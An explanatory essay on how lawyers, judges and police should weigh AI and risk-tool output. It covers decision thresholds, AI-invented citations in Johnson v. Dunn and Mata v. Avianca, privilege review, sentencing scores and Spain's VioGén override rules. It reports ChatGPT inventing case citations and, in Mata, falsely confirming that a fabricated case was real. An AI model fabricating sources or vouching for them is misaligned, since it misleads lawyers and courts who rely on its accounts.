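A lawyer can have good reason to believe that an AI's citation is genuine and still be wrong to file it unchecked. Suppose looking up a case takes 5 minutes, while the extra work, penalties and lost trust from filing an invented one would be as bad for her and her client as losing 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance that the case is invented is more than 5 in 6,000, so she would have to be over 99.9% sure the case is real to skip the check.

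Being 99% sure of each citation falls far short of that. If a brief has 30 citations and the errors are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one is false.

The law also requires this check. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs most kinds of court filing certifies that its legal arguments are sound to the best of her belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". An honest belief without that inquiry isn't enough, just as honest belief wasn't enough for the man with the haystack.

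*Johnson v. Dunn*, decided by a federal judge in Alabama in July 2025, shows how a lawyer can go wrong while believing something true. A partner at a large firm had used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions, to support points of law that he thought were well established. He didn't look the cases up, and some did not exist. The judge publicly reprimanded him and two colleagues who had let the motions go out under their names. She also removed all three from the case and referred them to the state bar. (Rule 11 doesn't cover motions about discovery, so she relied on the court's inherent powers.)

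His belief about the law was not evidence that these particular cases were real. An AI can attach an invented citation to a correct statement of law, and because the statement is correct, the citation looks more plausible than it should.

Asking the AI again is a poor check, because the second answer comes from the same source as the first and is likely to repeat its errors. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied was real, and it answered that it was. A legal database would have shown within minutes that the case did not exist. The judge fined the lawyer, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

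The same reasoning applies when an AI reports that a higher court has overruled a case the lawyer is relying on, and she thinks it has confused two cases with similar names. Rule 3.3 requires lawyers to disclose binding decisions that they know go directly against their client, if the other side hasn't mentioned them. She doesn't have to believe the AI, but she can settle the question in a few minutes by checking the database, so it would be foolish to file the brief without doing so.

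### Following a supervisor, but not an AI

The Model Rules sometimes let a lawyer act on an answer she thinks is wrong. Suppose a junior lawyer believes that her firm can't take on a new client because it once acted for his business partner, but her supervisor concludes that there is no conflict of interest. Under Rule 5.2, the junior doesn't break the rules if she follows a supervisory lawyer's "reasonable resolution of an arguable question of professional duty". She can work for the client while still believing that the firm should have refused him.

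The rule doesn't protect her if the question has only one reasonable answer. A supervisor can't authorise her to cite a case that doesn't exist, and under the first part of Rule 5.2, a lawyer remains bound by the rules even when she acts on someone else's orders.

If an AI had told her there was no conflict, she would have no such protection. The rule's wording covers only supervisory lawyers, and there are good reasons not to extend it to AI.

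Under the official comment on the rule, someone has to decide an arguable question, and that authority ordinarily belongs to the supervisor. Two lawyers on the same case can't follow opposite answers. But a lawyer can continue working without agreeing with an AI, because only the lawyer will act.

The supervisor also answers for the decision. A disciplinary body can punish her if her resolution is unreasonable, so someone is still responsible when the junior is excused. An AI has no licence that a disciplinary body could suspend, so excusing the junior for following it would leave the client with no lawyer who had taken responsibility for the answer.

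In its guidance on how lawyers should manage AI tools, Opinion 512 draws on Rule 5.3, which makes lawyers responsible for supervising help from people who aren't lawyers. It would be odd to let a lawyer avoid responsibility by blaming a tool she is supposed to supervise.

An AI might one day judge conflicts of interest more accurately than most supervisors do. That would be a reason to give its answer more weight as evidence, and perhaps to consult it every time, but greater accuracy wouldn't make anyone answerable for its mistakes. If following the AI were a complete defence, lawyers would have a strong personal reason to follow it even when they had good grounds to think it was wrong, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

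A harder case is a supervisor who emails the junior an answer copied from the AI. The junior has a supervisor's resolution on paper, but if the supervisor hasn't thought about the question, she probably hasn't resolved it. A junior who knows this should ask her to resolve it.

### Reviewing documents for privilege

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests, but it can usually withhold privileged ones, such as confidential legal advice from a lawyer to her client. Companies may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails, so lawyers have for years used software to sort them.

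Suppose a lawyer thinks an email about delivery dates is ordinary, and gives it a 1% chance of being privileged. An AI with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 marks it as privileged, perhaps because a company lawyer was copied in. Disclosing a privileged email could reveal the client's strategy, so she thinks that is 50 times as bad as withholding an ordinary one. Her threshold for withholding is therefore 1/51, or about 2%.

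The AI's verdict multiplies the odds by 9, which raises her credence from 1% to 8.3%. The expected cost is 4.2 if she discloses the email and 0.9 if she withholds it, so she should withhold it, even though there is an 11 in 12 chance that it is ordinary.

A party that withholds a document as privileged must claim the privilege openly and describe the document well enough for the other side to challenge the claim. The lawyer must also certify discovery responses after a reasonable inquiry, and Model Rule 3.4 forbids unlawfully obstructing another party's access to evidence. She can't honestly claim a privilege that she thinks almost certainly doesn't exist. The radiologist, by contrast, could keep a patient overnight without claiming anything about his scan.

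What she can do is hold the email back for a few days while a senior colleague reads it. If his sensitivity and specificity are 0.95 and his errors are independent, there are two possible results:

- He thinks it is privileged. Her credence rises to 63%, and she can claim the privilege in good faith.
- He thinks it is ordinary. Her credence falls to about 0.5%, which is below the threshold, and she hands the email over.

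His reading reduces the expected cost from 0.92 to 0.25, before counting his time. So the AI's verdict justifies a precaution but not a claim of privilege.

Legal rules can also change how bad a miss is. Under Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that accidentally discloses a privileged document in a federal case keeps the privilege if it took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and then acted promptly to correct it. According to the rule's explanatory note, using advanced software to screen documents may count as reasonable steps, depending on the circumstances. The parties can also ask the judge to order in advance that disclosure won't waive the privilege. If such an order reduced the cost ratio from 50 to 5, the threshold would rise to 17%, and the lawyer could disclose the email without asking her colleague. The ratio would not fall to zero, because the other side would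 still know what the email said.

The harm from a false alarm is harder to weigh because it falls mostly on the opponent. If the lawyer reads 10,000 emails as ordinary and 1% are privileged, the AI will mark 1,080 of them as privileged, of which 990 really are ordinary. One of those 990 might be the email that would win the opponent's case. Her client would want her to withhold it, which is why the law doesn't let the two of them decide how much worse one error is than the other.

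### Judges who follow a risk score

Some rules require judges to give reasons when they use a prediction, and others require reasons when they reject one. The predictions usually come from statistical scoring tools that are simpler than the radiologist's AI, but judges can disagree with them in the same ways that a radiologist can disagree with the AI.

The best-known American decision is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. He argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, partly because the tool's maker kept its method secret.

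The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence but limited what judges can do with the scores. They can't use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether that person can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors support the sentence, the Wisconsin Law Journal (2016) reported. The scores must come with warnings about the tool's limitations, according to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016).

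*Loomis* therefore places a greater burden on judges who use the tool than on those who ignore it. A judge who thinks a high score is wrong can set it aside, and the court expects her to use this discretion. She must explain the sentence anyway, so disagreeing with the score creates no extra work.

How a judge may use a score is less clear. Concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Considering evidence is pointless if it can never change the decision. The majority's list of permitted uses, which includes diverting low-risk offenders from prison and setting the conditions of probation, helps a little. In effect, a judge may count a low score in favor of keeping someone out of prison but should not imprison someone because of a high one.

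Justice Abrahamson wanted more on the record than the majority did. She concluded that a judge who considers such a tool must set out a meaningful process of reasoning about its relevance, strengths and weaknesses. The weakness of the majority's version is that a judge can cite the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record in almost any case, even if the score was what persuaded her.

### Judges who depart from one

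Under the New Jersey Legislature's *Section 2A:162-23* (2019), a judge whose pretrial release order contradicts a recommendation in the risk assessment must explain why in the document that releases the defendant. The New Jersey Supreme Court enforced this requirement in *State v. Baker* (2017), where a judge had given no written reasons for releasing a defendant despite a recommendation to detain him. The court sent the case back for the judge to write the explanation, but didn't order the defendant's detention.

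The New Jersey Legislature's *Section 2A:162-21* (2023) requires written findings and reasons for every order of detention before trial, including when the judge follows a recommendation to detain. Without this requirement, the rule on explaining departures would seem to favour detention, because a judge who followed such a recommendation would have nothing to explain. The table combines the two provisions.

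| The assessment recommends | The judge orders | Do these provisions require written reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release on the recommended terms | No |
| Release | Detention | Yes, as for any detention |
| Detention | Detention | Yes, as for any detention |
| Detention | Release | Yes, because it is a departure |

A judge must give written reasons for detaining someone even when the AI recommends detention. Only a release that the AI also recommends needs no reasons, which fits the view that wrongful detention is a serious error. In Kentucky, by contrast, the recommendations were all lenient, so only judges who made stricter decisions had to explain themselves.

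A New Jersey judge may depart from a recommendation without thinking that the risk assessment is wrong. Detention before trial generally requires clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be enough. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that a defendant will flee whatever conditions she sets. She believes he will flee, but she should release him, because 60% falls short of that standard. She should give this reason in her explanation so that readers don't conclude the assessment was wrong about him.

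China's published rules give judges more freedom than press reports suggest. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Fields* (December 2022) says AI output may be used only as a reference. Judges must make the decisions and bear responsibility for them, and users can decline an AI's help or stop using it at any time. The document doesn't require written reasons for rejecting an AI's suggestion.

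Five months earlier, the *South China Morning Post* had reported that judges had to consult an AI on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. The later document may have relaxed that requirement, or courts may have kept it as part of their internal management. The document also lets court managers use AI output when supervising judges and encourages systems that warn of judgments that deviate from the usual pattern. A judge who expects such a warning to bring questions from her superiors may feel pressure to conform even if no law requires her to explain herself.

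England and Wales have neither kind of rule. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) requires judges to check the accuracy of any information from an AI before they use it. Judges must read the underlying documents themselves, and they are personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. But they generally don't have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so a judge who asked an AI about a point of law and rejected its answer would not normally have to mention the AI's answer.

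That is reasonable for chatbots, which are the main kind of AI the guidance covers. The guidance recommends against using them for legal analysis, and the judge's published reasons should be assessed on their own merits. It would be harder to defend for a tool that scored defendants, because a defendant can't challenge a score he doesn't know about.

The guidance also says chatbots are perhaps best suited to giving "non-definitive confirmation". A judge who used one this way would also have to take its disagreement seriously and go back to the statute.

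### Spain's one-way override

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer fills in a form about the couple, and the system rates the risk as low, medium, high or extreme. Police had used it to assess more than 831,500 women by January 2025. According to news reports, officers are allowed to raise the rating but not lower it.

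The current protocol confirms this. Under the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), a Spanish interior ministry order that took effect on 30 June 2025, the protocol's rules provide only for raising a rating, both at the first assessment and at later ones. An officer may raise it if he has evidence that the form doesn't capture and thinks a higher rating is necessary to protect the woman. The order also refers in broad terms to officers agreeing or disagreeing with the system when they decide, but they must do so under those rules.

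The requirement of evidence from outside the form resembles Raz's limit on preemption, which leaves people free to use reasons the authority hasn't considered. Here, though, outside evidence can only raise a woman's risk rating, not lower it.

Each rating level immediately brings compulsory protection measures. Officers can add to these but can't leave any out. They must reassess an extreme case within 72 hours and a high-risk one within 7 days, while a low-risk case can wait 60 or 90 days.

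An officer can do all of this without believing the rating, or even the woman's account, because the officer is acting on a risk, as the radiologist does when she keeps her patient. According to the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), an earlier official guide, a rating estimates the probability of a specific risk and never proves the facts the woman has reported.

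The protocol treats giving a woman too little protection as far worse than giving her too much. The cut-offs between levels already partly reflect this judgement, and the one-way rule goes further. The rule assumes that when an officer wants to lower a rating, the danger that he is wrong outweighs the benefit if he is right.

An invented example shows when that would be true. Suppose officers want to reduce the protection for 100 women. Protecting a woman who would have been safe counts as 1 unit of harm, and failing to protect one who is then attacked counts as 20. If 2 of the 100 would be attacked without protection, keeping it for all of them does 98 units of harm and removing it does 40, so the officers should be allowed to reduce it. If 8 would be attacked, keeping it does 92 units and removing it does 160, so the rule should prevent the reduction. The break-even point is again 4.8%.

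Counting attacks on women whose ratings stayed high would not give the real figure, because the protection may have prevented some attacks. The police would also need to know which ratings officers had wanted to lower. They could ask officers to record the rating they would have chosen, even though their choice would have no effect.

Unnecessary protection takes up officers' time, which may leave other women with less attention. It also subjects the man to checks, though he may not have been convicted of anything, and the woman herself may not want the measures. Under the protocol, police can close a case because she has clearly and repeatedly refused protection if the risk is low or medium and there is no court order, but not if the risk is high or extreme.

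The EU's AI Act could pose a problem because it requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override its output. But VioGén may not count as AI under the Act. According to the protocol, the system doesn't use machine learning, and its cut-offs don't change as it operates.

An officer who can't lower a rating openly might do it by changing the answers on the form. He fills in the form himself and can revise it until the case file goes to the judge, within a limit of 72 hours. If he thinks a woman is exaggerating, he could mark a threat as "not known" instead of "yes", and the records would show no disagreement between him and the system. If officers could lower ratings openly, with written reasons and a supervisor's approval, there would at least be evidence of the disagreement.

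The one-way rule also doesn't help a woman whose rating is too low unless an officer raises it. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish non-profit, reported that officers kept the automatic rating in about 95% of cases under an earlier protocol. The figure doesn't show how many of those ratings were wrong. But if missing a dangerous man is the worse error, the police should worry most about the low ratings that officers doubted but didn't raise.
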